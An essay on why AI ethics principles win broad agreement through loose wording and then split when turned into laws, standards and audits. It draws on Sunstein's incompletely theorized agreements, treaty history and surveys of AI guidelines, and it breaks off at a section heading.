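# Why AI principles win agreement through vagueness and then fracture when operationalized

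## What an incompletely theorized agreement is

An incompletely theorized agreement leaves unsettled either the reasons for it or what it requires in particular cases. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how people who disagree about liberty and equality can still make law together. The idea describes the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) rather well. Governments, companies and scholars widely accept that AI should be fair, transparent and under human control, but they agree far less about what a law, a technical standard or an inspection should demand to uphold those principles.

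Three parties could sincerely sign the statement "AI should remain under human control" for different reasons and with different ideas of what it requires. A defence ministry signs because commanders want weapons that follow orders, and its officials picture an officer approving a mission before launch. A campaign group signs because its members think only a person may decide to kill, and they picture a ban on any weapon that picks its own targets. A software company signs because hospitals will not buy a diagnostic tool that doctors cannot overrule, and its managers picture an override button. A drone that an officer launches, and that then chooses what to hit, would satisfy the ministry and appal the campaigners, while the company has no view on drones. The three can keep agreeing until someone has to write down what control means for a particular machine.

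### Three ways to leave an agreement unfinished

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the text of the Tanner Lectures at Harvard, Sunstein (1994) asked how law is possible among people who sharply disagree about basic values. He answered that they rarely finish the argument. They stop where they can agree, and they can stop in different places.

People often accept a general principle but disagree about what it entails. In one of Sunstein's examples, everyone knows that murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. Sunstein described such an agreement as "incompletely specified".

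People may also agree on a mid-level principle without sharing a theory that justifies it or agreeing on how it applies to particular cases. For example, many people believe that government may not discriminate by race, but they have no large theory of equality and disagree about whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are high.

Sunstein was mainly interested, though, in agreement on particulars, where people accept the same concrete rule or outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. One person wants the law to protect endangered species because she believes humans have a duty to nature. Another thinks the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third hopes an obscure one will yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same statute without settling which of them is right.

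The best worked example in the lectures is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set sentences by their power to deter, but nobody had evidence that linked fine differences in punishment to differences in crime. So the commissioners gave up on theory and used the average of past sentences as their baseline, giving modest reasons wherever they departed from it. This let them agree on guidelines without any commissioner having to renounce a philosophy of punishment. Sunstein admitted that past practice may rest on ignorance or prejudice, and that people can agree on a bad rule.

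Sunstein defended such agreements partly because judges are busy and have to decide cases anyway, and partly because any single theory of free speech or property is likely to be too crude for the range of values at stake. He also thought that leaving theory out makes defeat easier to bear. The losing side in a case will "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court has not ruled against its deepest convictions. And if a legal system has not permanently settled on a theory of equality, its courts can later revise their view of whom equality protects.

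These arguments support agreement on particulars, and they do not automatically carry over to AI principles, most of which are incompletely specified agreements. The imaginary signatories above also differ in their reasons, which puts their sentence close to Sunstein's mid-level case, but the missing applications cause the trouble, and the differing reasons do little harm. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), a law review article, describes how participants in a well-functioning legal system turn to something more particular when they disagree on an abstraction. People who draft AI principles tend to do the reverse. When they cannot agree on whether a given hiring tool is fair, they can still agree that hiring tools should be fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that the ethics documents converged on principles but not on how to operationalize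 them, that is, how to turn them into something that people can require, measure or check.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, called agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech or equality under the law "crucial to constitution-making as a social practice". Such agreements allow people who could never agree on a code of permitted speech to found a state together. But a constitution usually comes with courts that can decide with authority what "equality" requires in a particular case. A declaration of AI ethics usually comes with no such institution, and that difference seems to matter more than the degree of abstraction.

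Someone has to decide what a vague principle requires, and it is rarely the people who signed the agreement. In Sunstein's example, American legislators agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or should provide "a margin of safety", then leave the specification to regulatory agencies, staffed by "people who were not parties to the agreement". With AI, those people include engineers on standards committees, auditors and company compliance staff. They may never have met the drafters, and they have their own employers and habits of thought. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) observes that even units of the same company, with a common policy, may interpret fairness or transparency differently depending on their region, their sector's norms and their experience with responsible AI.

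### How this differs from Rawls's overlapping consensus

An incompletely theorized agreement is easy to confuse with an overlapping consensus, a related idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy could be stable when its citizens hold irreconcilable religious and moral doctrines. His answer was that they could all affirm the same conception of political justice for different reasons. In his model case, one citizen supports basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration, another because of a general liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's, and a third supports them as political values that need no deeper doctrine.

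Rawls distinguished this kind of consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as it suits everyone. A typical example is a treaty between rival states. Each state keeps to the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, and each would pursue its aims to the other's detriment if conditions changed. We can tell a consensus from a truce by asking what a party would do if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could accept toleration while neither side was able to win, but both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either would have abandoned toleration once it became dominant.

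Sunstein noted in a footnote that Rawls was mostly interested in people who disagree on particulars but can agree on abstractions, whereas he was interested in people who disagree on abstractions but can agree on particulars. AI principles are agreements on abstractions, but they fit Rawls's account badly because he required more than shared wording. Citizens in an overlapping consensus affirm the same principles on moral grounds, and they need shared guidelines for enquiry and rules for weighing evidence so that they can tell whether an institution satisfies those principles. Without these, Rawls wrote, an agreement on justice is "worthless—not an effective agreement at all". A government and a company that both endorse fair AI but have no common way to establish whether a given system is fair do not have the kind of agreement Rawls described.

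The question about dominance is still useful. If a government supports strict human control of weapons while its rivals lead in autonomous weapons, but loses interest once it has caught up, its support was always a *modus vivendi*. More precise wording would not have turned that support into a conviction.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested words

The complaint that AI principles are "vague" covers at least three faults. A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Human control" is vague because a person with ten minutes to stop a machine controls it and a person with a hundredth of a second does not, but no exact point divides the two. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, as "transparency" does if one reader takes it to mean telling people that they are talking to a machine and another takes it to mean explaining how the machine reached its answer. A concept is contested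 when people dispute its proper use and that dispute is part of having the concept, and fairness is the obvious candidate.

Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for certain concepts proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Respectable arguments and evidence sustain these genuine disputes, but no argument will end them. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) lists Gallie's conditions. The concept must carry value, be complex enough for reasonable people to weigh its parts differently, and stay open to revision, and the disputants must all claim that their uses derive from a shared original example. More precision will fix a vague word, but a drafter who imposes a single definition on a contested concept has only taken a side in the dispute.

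Vagueness is not always a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* compares a speed limit with a rule against careless driving. The speed limit is fairly precise, and it is usually clear whether a driver has kept to it. But carelessness takes too many forms for any single measurement to capture, so legislators also write an abstract standard and deliberately leave whoever applies it to work out how much care one driver owes another. This mostly works, because a court can settle each dispute as it arises.

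Concrete words do not remove the problem either. In the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court told them to convict, since Parliament had meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage whatever they carry. The courts seem to have disagreed about whether to follow the statute's purpose or to insist that criminal offences be clearly spelled out, and the dictionary meaning of "vehicle" could not settle that question.

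*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) uses a well-known example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it also covers bicycles, an ambulance on an emergency call or a military truck mounted as a memorial. Hart distinguished a settled core of meaning from a penumbra around it, where the judge must use discretion. Each decision then becomes a precedent for the next, so over the years a loose rule acquires fairly definite content. An AI principle such as fairness will leave more cases unsettled than the word "vehicle" does. It can acquire content in the same way, but only if somebody decides cases under it and others treat those decisions as binding.

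Drafters sometimes leave wording open on purpose so that parties with different aims can accept it, a practice called strategic ambiguity. Diplomats often call it constructive ambiguity, and their treaties supply most of the older evidence on whether it works. Strategic ambiguity covers vague and contested wording as well as wording that is ambiguous in the strict sense.

### The idea comes to AI policy

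In 2021 two AI governance researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that people working on AI policy should use incompletely theorized agreements deliberately. They were worried that their field was split between scholars who concentrated on harms already visible, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who concentrated on the dangers of far more capable future systems. Stix and Maas thought the gap was narrower than it looked, and they feared that public quarrels would lead policymakers to treat both camps as interest groups. They pointed to nanotechnology, where a bitter public debate between the field's leading figures in 2003 left behind a caricature of the whole subject. They contrasted this with the community of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems during the Cold War, who kept a high level of agreement on concrete policy goals and helped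 prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps back the same policies for their own reasons. Both could support measures against AI-generated disinformation, for instance, one because disinformation damages elections now, and the other because a society that cannot tell what is true will handle later and larger dangers badly. Stix and Maas set two conditions for setting a theoretical dispute aside. The dispute must look intractable, at least for the near term or within the time available, and the parties must urgently need to act on a practical matter they share. They conceded that a critic might dispute either condition in the case of AI, and that recommending the method assumes both.

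Stix and Maas also gave three limits. Such an agreement can be brittle, because people who never examined their differences do not know where those differences will resurface. It is also a stopgap, and reaching one too early may cut off a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The third limit, which bears most on AI principles, is that people may carelessly agree on broad values and never reach a policy. Stix and Maas contrasted a certification scheme with named safety tests, which people can carry out, with the principle that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which grounds no particular action. They regarded the second outcome as worse than having no such agreement, since it discourages people from arguing openly about the principle and gives them no policy in exchange.

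Stix and Maas thought the case for such agreements held despite these limits. To address the last limit, they proposed tying each agreement closely to concrete policy goals. The warning about broad values is sound, but it leaves open whether broad values might be a useful first step before the parties work down to policies. Stix and Maas had no long record of AI law on which to test that.

Caputo applies the idea to training AI models. Developers who ask the public what principles a model should follow are likely, Caputo argues, to get "vague agreement over good-sounding concepts without a clear sense of what they mean". Caputo suggests working from cases. When a person picks a principle such as fairness, a language model would generate examples of its application, and the person would mark which ones match what they had in mind. Developers could then look for people who chose different principles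 but decided the same cases alike. That would be agreement on particulars in Sunstein's sense, though Caputo offers the scheme as a sketch and reports no trial of it. One worry, which Caputo also raises, is that a model asked for examples may produce typical ones, which people already agree about.

### From principle to audit

A principle such as human control goes through several stages before it affects any machine. The stages differ in who writes the text and in what happens to people who do not comply.

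A *principle* states an aim. Anyone can write one, and usually nobody is penalised for falling short of it. A *law* creates duties that an authority can enforce. For example, a legislature might require every company that screens job applicants with AI to appoint a reviewer with the power to reverse the result. A *standard* is a technical document, typically written by a committee of experts, that sets out how to meet a requirement and how to test whether it has been met. It might specify what information the reviewer must see on the screen, or how to measure the reviewer's tendency to approve whatever the machine suggests. Following a standard is normally voluntary, unless a law or contract attaches consequences to it. An *audit* examines a particular system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. The auditor of the hiring tool has to report whether the reviewer at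 this company, with this caseload, can actually reverse a decision.

Each stage forces a choice that the previous one left open. People who sincerely accept the principle may object to the law, or accept the law and object to the number that the standards committee picks. An organization can also comply at one stage and defeat the purpose at another. For example, a reviewer with four seconds per applicant has the legal power to overrule the machine but hardly ever uses it.

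The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains all these stages, so much of what follows refers to it. The Act bans a short list of practices outright. It places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI in the safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act also covers *general-purpose models*, the large models that other companies build into many products. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Some lighter disclosure duties apply across these groups.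 *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises Article 50 as requiring that people learn when they are interacting with an AI system and that synthetic content carry a mark. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which are European standards. Once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, those who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. What counts as "effective" human oversight of a high-risk system therefore depends heavily on the committee that writes the standard.

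### When disagreement counts against the wording

Suppose two governments endorse human control of weapons and each then writes a rule. The rules may *converge*, if both require an officer to approve every strike. They may *differ compatibly*, if one requires approval in advance, the other requires an officer who watches and can abort, and each government accepts the other's arrangement as good enough. Lawyers call different rules functionally equivalent when they can serve the same purpose. The principle may also *fracture*, if the governments give it incompatible meanings and refuse, repeal or ignore the result. For example, if one government reads human control as a ban on weapons that select targets, and the other reads it as permission to build them as long as an officer presses the launch button, no arrangement will be acceptable to both.

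A fracture is weak evidence against the wording unless we know when the disagreement began. If the two governments already held incompatible views when they signed, the loose wording hid a dispute and can fairly be blamed for the later quarrel. Draft texts, negotiating statements and the interpretations that parties announced at the time can show whether they did. If the governments meant much the same thing, and one backed out after an election, or because compliance proved expensive or a competitor had pulled ahead, the wording did not cause the break, since parties back out of precise promises too.

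In many real cases, loose wording and a later change of interests will both contribute to the breakdown. Loose wording can make an agreement easier to leave, because a party whose interests have changed can reinterpret its promise and avoid the embarrassment of breaking it. The wording is then partly to blame, but less than if it had concealed a dispute from the start. Even where the parties disagreed from the start, a precise text might have made them settle their differences during negotiations, or it might equally have prevented an agreement.

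## What earlier international agreements show about vague wording, 1945 to 2016

Several loosely worded international agreements long predate AI principles and are old enough for their results to be studied. Loose wording seems to help states that disagree sign an agreement, though less reliably than negotiators tend to assume. The evidence is somewhat better that states then do little to carry out the loosely worded parts.

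### A list of rights without a shared reason

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* on 10 December 1948, with no votes against and eight abstentions. The year before, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, had asked thinkers around the world what human rights rest on. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the survey, wrote in UNESCO's magazine that the answers reflected nearly every national group and ideological approach. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who promoted the project, later told a story about people with violently opposed ideologies who had drawn up a list of rights. When someone expressed astonishment, they replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why". Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* retells the story as a scene from the drafting of the Declaration, but Pallares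 Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, describes Maritain's part in the drafting as marginal. The story is therefore better evidence of how Maritain understood the agreement than of how the drafters reached it.

Maritain's account fits Sunstein's agreement on particulars, but only some of the articles are particulars. The drafters banned slavery and the slave trade (Article 4), ruled out punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time (Article 11), required the free consent of both spouses to a marriage (Article 16) and called for elections by secret vote (Article 21). A Catholic and a communist could defend these articles for different reasons and still agree on what breaches them. Other articles state open principles, such as workers' rights to "just and favourable" pay (Article 23) and a "reasonable" limit on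 their hours (Article 24), and everyone's right to an "adequate" standard of living (Article 25). Article 5 falls in between, since people agree on what torture is more readily than on what counts as "degrading treatment". Article 29 also lets states limit rights to meet "the just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare", so even some of the concrete articles depend on an open one.

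The drafters knew that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would not settle what states had to do. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Rapport de la Commission des droits de l'homme* (1948) contains a draft declaration, a separate draft covenant that would bind states, and a chapter on implementation. The General Assembly adopted the declaration that December, but it did not adopt the two covenants that resulted until 1966. Agreeing on a list of rights was clearly easier than agreeing on binding obligations, though loose wording was not the only reason for the delay. The Cold War divided the same governments, and a binding text had greater consequences for them.

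### Resolution 1441, an ambiguity everyone could see

On 8 November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq and claimed the Council had authorised the invasion. France and Russia said it had not. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) explains how the resolution's five-page text could plausibly support both positions.

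| Wording | The case that the Council had authorised war | The case that it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was in "material breach" of earlier resolutions | The breach revived the authority to use force that the Council gave in 1990 and merely suspended in the 1991 ceasefire | The ceasefire ended that authority, and the Council attached no legal consequence to the breach |
| Iraq would face "serious consequences" | Iraq had a "final opportunity", and everyone knew what would follow | The Council's customary phrase for authorising force is "all necessary means", which is absent |
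| The Council would "convene immediately" to "consider" any reported failure | Members had to discuss the failure but did not have to decide anything | The Council kept the matter in its own hands |

The British government pointed out that some members had tried and failed to make the text require a further decision. Its opponents pointed out that every member, including Britain and the United States, had publicly confirmed after the vote that the resolution contained no "automaticity", meaning no automatic trigger for war. No international court had jurisdiction to settle the dispute.

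Byers argued that the members deliberately left the wording ambiguous. Their lawyers had worked on the text for weeks without ruling out either reading, while the two camps pressed for opposite results. He also cited press reports that in February 2003 the French ambassador in Washington, Jean-David Levitte, urged the Americans to drop their attempt at a second resolution and "agree to disagree". Those reports are second-hand, so the argument rests mainly on the text and the governments' known positions, which seems enough to support it.

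Each side had reasons to accept a vague text. The British government faced sceptical voters and needed a respectable legal argument. France and Russia wanted inspections, which would at least postpone the war. They also feared that the United States would otherwise justify an invasion as self-defence against a threat that was still developing. That argument could have loosened the rules on the use of force for every country, whereas a disputed resolution limited the damage to one case.

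The wording therefore neither caused this dispute nor hid it. Before drafting began, President Bush already meant to remove Saddam Hussein, and other governments meant to prevent that. But the wording did make the war easier for Britain to defend at home. Byers thought the realistic alternative was no resolution at all, and he may be right. Still, the members seem to have trusted one another's drafting less afterwards. They worded their next major resolution on Iraq, in May 2003, tightly so that nobody could claim it retroactively approved the war.

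Resolution 1441 had precedents. After the 1967 Six-Day War, the English text of a Security Council resolution called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", while the French text called for withdrawal from *the* occupied territories. Some delegates said they would accept only one of the two versions. In 1975 the General Assembly adopted two contradictory resolutions on Korea on the same day, under the same number. Klabbers (2025) takes the title of *Disagreement Reduced to Writing* from the jurist Philip Allott and argues that the phrase describes most treaties beyond the simplest bargains.

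An ambiguous text can still favour one side. Byers observed that the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property allows members to refuse patents on plants but requires them to protect plant varieties. The members agreed to review this provision later, and because the agreement as a whole exists to strengthen intellectual property, states that want plant patents would enter that review with an advantage.

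### The Paris Principles as a near-experiment

Case histories like these cannot easily show whether loose wording weakens compliance. Negotiators usually save it for provisions that states dislike, and states might have neglected those provisions however they were worded. In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram (2016) avoided this problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, in which loose wording had ended up in easy and hard provisions more or less by accident. The Principles are non-binding recommendations on national human rights institutions, independent public bodies that monitor how a government treats its own residents.

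The Principles came out of a three-day UN workshop that few people expected to produce anything. Fifty people from 35 countries attended, and only a few represented governments. A working group of four, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, wrote a draft behind the scenes, and the full meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged and without a vote in December 1993, so governments had almost no chance to weaken the features they feared. The drafters drew on the French and Australian commissions because they knew them. Few Latin American ombudsmen had come, and one participant recalled not knowing that the *Defensor del Pueblo*, the Spanish model for them, existed. Features typical of ombudsmen therefore tended to be optional or missing.

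Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that such an institution might have and recorded which ones each of 107 countries included when it founded its own. They coded a recommendation as firm if its language was precise and unconditional, usually with "shall", and as flexible if it was vague, optional or hedged, usually with "may". Eight safeguards were firm, among them a basis in law and the power to start an investigation. Nine were flexible, including the powers to hear individual complaints and to compel evidence. The drafters left out the other five, such as protection for the institution's leaders against dismissal without cause. A second scholar repeated the coding and agreed on 21 of the 22.

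The firm safeguards do not appear to have been easier to adopt than the flexible ones, which matters because the comparison would be worthless if they had been. Institutions founded before the workshop had, on average, 63% of the safeguards that became firm and 64% of those that became flexible. Experts later rated the two groups as equally hard to implement, at about 2.5 on a five-point scale. They rated the firm ones somewhat more important, 4.5 against 4.0, though the Principles may have influenced that opinion.

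Among institutions founded after the workshop, the estimated probability that a country adopted a safeguard was 0.55 if the drafters had omitted it and 0.74 if they had firmly recommended it. Flexible recommendations had no detectable effect compared with omission. The gap between omitted and firmly recommended safeguards was largest in authoritarian states, where the probabilities were 0.42 and 0.81, compared with 0.60 and 0.73 in democracies. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments want international credit without a strong domestic monitor, so they adopt the safeguards that critics could check against the text and little else.

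Nearly all the national human rights institutions founded before 1991 could hear individual complaints, but the Paris Principles say only that an institution "may" have this power. Chile, a democracy that had recently been a dictatorship, left it out when it created its own institution in 2009. The minister Antonio Viera-Gallo defended the omission by arguing that the Principles did not treat the power as indispensable. A UN representative objected that Chile's would be the only such institution in Latin America without it, but the Chilean government could still take pride in complying with the Principles.

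Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the workshop, though this evidence is more tentative because the two groups come from different countries. The probability of having a firmly recommended safeguard rose from 0.65 to 0.78. For flexible ones it fell from 0.65 to 0.58, a marginally significant drop, and among authoritarian states it fell from 0.64 to 0.44. Linos and Pegram suggest that these governments may have cut back on the flexible terms to make up for what they had conceded on the firm ones. If so, a weak recommendation can do harm, but the data do not really establish this, because omitted safeguards also became rarer in authoritarian states and the fall in flexible ones was not clearly larger. Authoritarian governments may simply have built weaker institutions wherever safeguards were not firmly recommended.

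The study has other limits, most of which Linos and Pegram acknowledge. They measured only the formal design of institutions, and only in countries that chose to create one. They found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created institutions sooner if the firm terms had been softer. They also concede that flexible terms might have more effect in agreements that states negotiate for themselves. A network of the institutions gave "A" grades to members with all the firmly recommended features, so the firm wording may have worked partly because members were graded on it. Many of the flexible terms were also clear but optional, such as the power to hear complaints. The results are therefore stronger evidence about optional terms than about vague words like "adequate".

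### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

Governments protected the ozone layer in two steps. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they promised to take "appropriate measures" and share research, without limiting any chemical. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to freeze their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and aerosols, and then to halve it by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) scores both texts from 0 to 2 on six aspects of precision, such as numerical targets and reporting. The Convention totals 4 out of 12 and the Protocol 10.

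Several things made the second step possible. Two months after the signing in Vienna, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A few companies in industrialised countries made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, backed international limits in 1986, when substitutes had begun to look feasible. The negotiators gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Kassab and Zaki add that environmental talks in that period depended on a small number of states, most of which had capable administrations.

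The Convention also helped, mainly by giving its members a procedure for adding protocols. The governments at Vienna had failed to agree on CFC controls, so they left them out and passed a resolution calling for further talks. Because they had postponed the dispute openly instead of hiding it behind a phrase that each side could read as a victory, nobody could claim afterwards that "appropriate measures" had already meant a particular cut.

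In 1990 the parties set up a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals. The fund came too late to explain the 1987 agreement, but it helped widen the membership. The poorer countries had objected largely to the cost, and Klabbers notes that states can often buy off a disagreement over interests, whereas a disagreement over values rarely has a workable compromise.

The same sequence worked less well for climate change. Governments signed a general convention in 1992 and followed it in 1997 with the Kyoto Protocol, which also scores 10 on Kassab and Zaki's criteria. The protocol set emissions targets for the United States but none for China, and the United States never ratified it. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments went back to looser terms, with a shared temperature goal and pledges that each country writes for itself.

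### How vague should a treaty be?

*Explaining vague language* (2024) sets out the economist Barton Lipman's result that when a speaker and a listener want the same thing, vague language can never serve them better than the best precise language. Any advantage of vague wording in a treaty probably has to come from something Lipman's model excludes, such as conflicting interests.

Kassab and Zaki built a model with conflicting interests. Every country benefits when any country cuts pollution, but each pays for its own cuts. A country that acts alone chooses an effort of *b/c*, where *b* is its own benefit from a unit of cuts and *c* reflects how fast the cost rises. If *n* countries ratify a treaty and act for their common benefit, each should choose *nb/c*. The treaty's precision, *a*, runs from 0 to 1, and *r* is the weight that a government gives to its international reputation relative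 to its voters. A government of average administrative capacity then chooses

effort = (1 − γ)(*b/c*) + γ(*nb/c*), where γ = *ar*/(1 + *ar*).

Suppose ten countries ratify and *b/c* is 1, so a government acting alone makes an effort of 1 and one cooperating fully makes an effort of 10. Under a perfectly vague treaty, γ is 0 and every government makes the same effort of 1 it would have made anyway. Precision makes broken promises visible, which affects only governments that mind being seen to break them. Under a perfectly precise treaty, a government with *r* = 1 makes an effort of 5.5, and one with *r* = 4 makes an effort of 8.2.

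In the model, whether precise terms drive countries away depends on who is negotiating. If most of the countries can carry out the terms, a country has a reason to join, because each new member raises the standard for the rest. If many can't, precise terms keep those countries out. If administrative capacity is spread evenly, an organiser who wants to avoid visible violations should prefer a vaguer text, because no country can clearly violate it.

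Studies disagree about whether vague wording leads more countries to join an agreement. Kassab and Zaki (2025), in *Agree to disagree?*, the published version of their study, report that vagueness generally made countries less willing to ratify five ozone and climate agreements, and that vague agreements went with higher carbon dioxide emissions. Five agreements are a very small sample, and two of them concern the ozone layer. In the 2020 version, a country's vagueness score counted only the agreements it had ratified, so the measure was partly built from the outcome it was meant to explain. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found the reverse, that specific obligations reduced ratification. Their evidence on this point is better, though it covers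 only treaties that negotiators managed to conclude. They also found that monitoring and enforcement clauses had no significant effect, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes attracted more members. A negotiator who wants more signatures can therefore offer assistance and keep the obligations specific.

Vague wording may not even help attract support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines ambiguity as the extent to which readers differ over a text's consequences, and tests whether more ambiguous statements bridge disagreement. The more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support, and they seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. Resolution 1441 did win over opponents, but its drafters had spent eight weeks fitting the words to one dispute.

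Some vague wording also comes from uncertainty. Tørstad and Wiborg's *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges* models pledges under the Paris Agreement and separates the ambiguity that governments choose from the uncertainty they cannot avoid. Governments that are unsure what they can deliver promise less, because they expect falling short to hurt them at home and abroad. Such a government might ask for vague wording even if it agrees with the goal.

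## How AI principles won wide agreement, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, companies, governments and international bodies published dozens of statements of AI principles, and by the end of 2021 nearly every government in the world had accepted at least one. Vague wording made agreement easier, because each party could interpret the principles in its own way. The main statements were also non-binding, which probably mattered as much.

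### From a conference vote to a UN recommendation

One of the earliest sets of AI principles came from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and it described the process in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The organisers looked for overlaps among existing reports, drew up a list and surveyed the participants in advance. At the meeting, small groups revised the list, sometimes producing several competing versions of one principle. All the participants then gave their view of every version, and the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of them supported. Twenty-three principles met that threshold, after discussions that Gizmodo described as often contentious.

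Requiring 90% agreement favours wording that few people object to, and people can accept such wording for opposite reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) warn against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed, agreed that nobody should make unjustified assumptions, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI was coming soon, which he thought was a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and to prepare for it.

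The principle on human control has a similar gap. It reads "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but does not specify which humans. A general who lets a drone pick its own targets has made such a choice. The list has nevertheless lasted. It has 5,720 signatures, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) analyses a resolution that would commit the state legislature to supporting the list.

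Public bodies soon wrote their own versions. In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy" AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the group's four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group also set out seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight".

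On 22 May 2019, ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The standard, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains five principles and five recommendations to governments, and is not legally binding. In a report on how governments had implemented it, the OECD (2024) listed as adherents all 38 members and eight other countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The European Union brought the total to 47, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

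At Osaka in June 2019, the G20 leaders took up principles drawn from the OECD text. This brought in China, India and Russia, none of which had adhered to the original by the end of 2023. It is a little unclear how firmly the leaders accepted the principles, because the OECD wrote in its introduction to the Recommendation that they "welcomed" them, but in its 2024 report that they "endorsed" them.

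The widest agreement came last, on 23 November 2021, when UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that all 193 members, including China and the United Kingdom, supported it. The United States, which left UNESCO in 2018 and rejoined in 2023, was not a member at the time. UNESCO (2021) asked states to apply the text "on a voluntary basis". It also declined to give a single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology.

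### What the documents had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and coded them under eleven principles. Of these documents, 88% dated from after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18, and more than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued guidelines of its own, so the survey measured agreement among a rather narrow group of authors.

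Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. The categories were broad, which made the agreement look stronger than it was. Calls for explanations, for disclosure or just for communication all counted as transparency, and the fairness category covered non-discrimination, diversity, access to data and the right to redress.

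Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines with these headings differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Some organizations that wanted transparency asked for source code, while others asked for information about a system's limitations, its use of data or its investors. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies also wrote much less often about discrimination, which is usually illegal, than about fairness and bias.

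In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues sorted the contents of a smaller set of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, transparency and explainability in 94%, and human control of technology in 69%. Jobin and colleagues had no category for human control. Their nearest one, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 of 84 documents. Human control therefore had less support than the other two principles, even as a general heading.

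*From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, compares five sets of AI principles, including those from the EU, the OECD and Beijing. It calls the consensus among them fragile because the drafters used slightly different terms and nobody could guarantee that they meant the same thing.

### How the OECD clauses won assent

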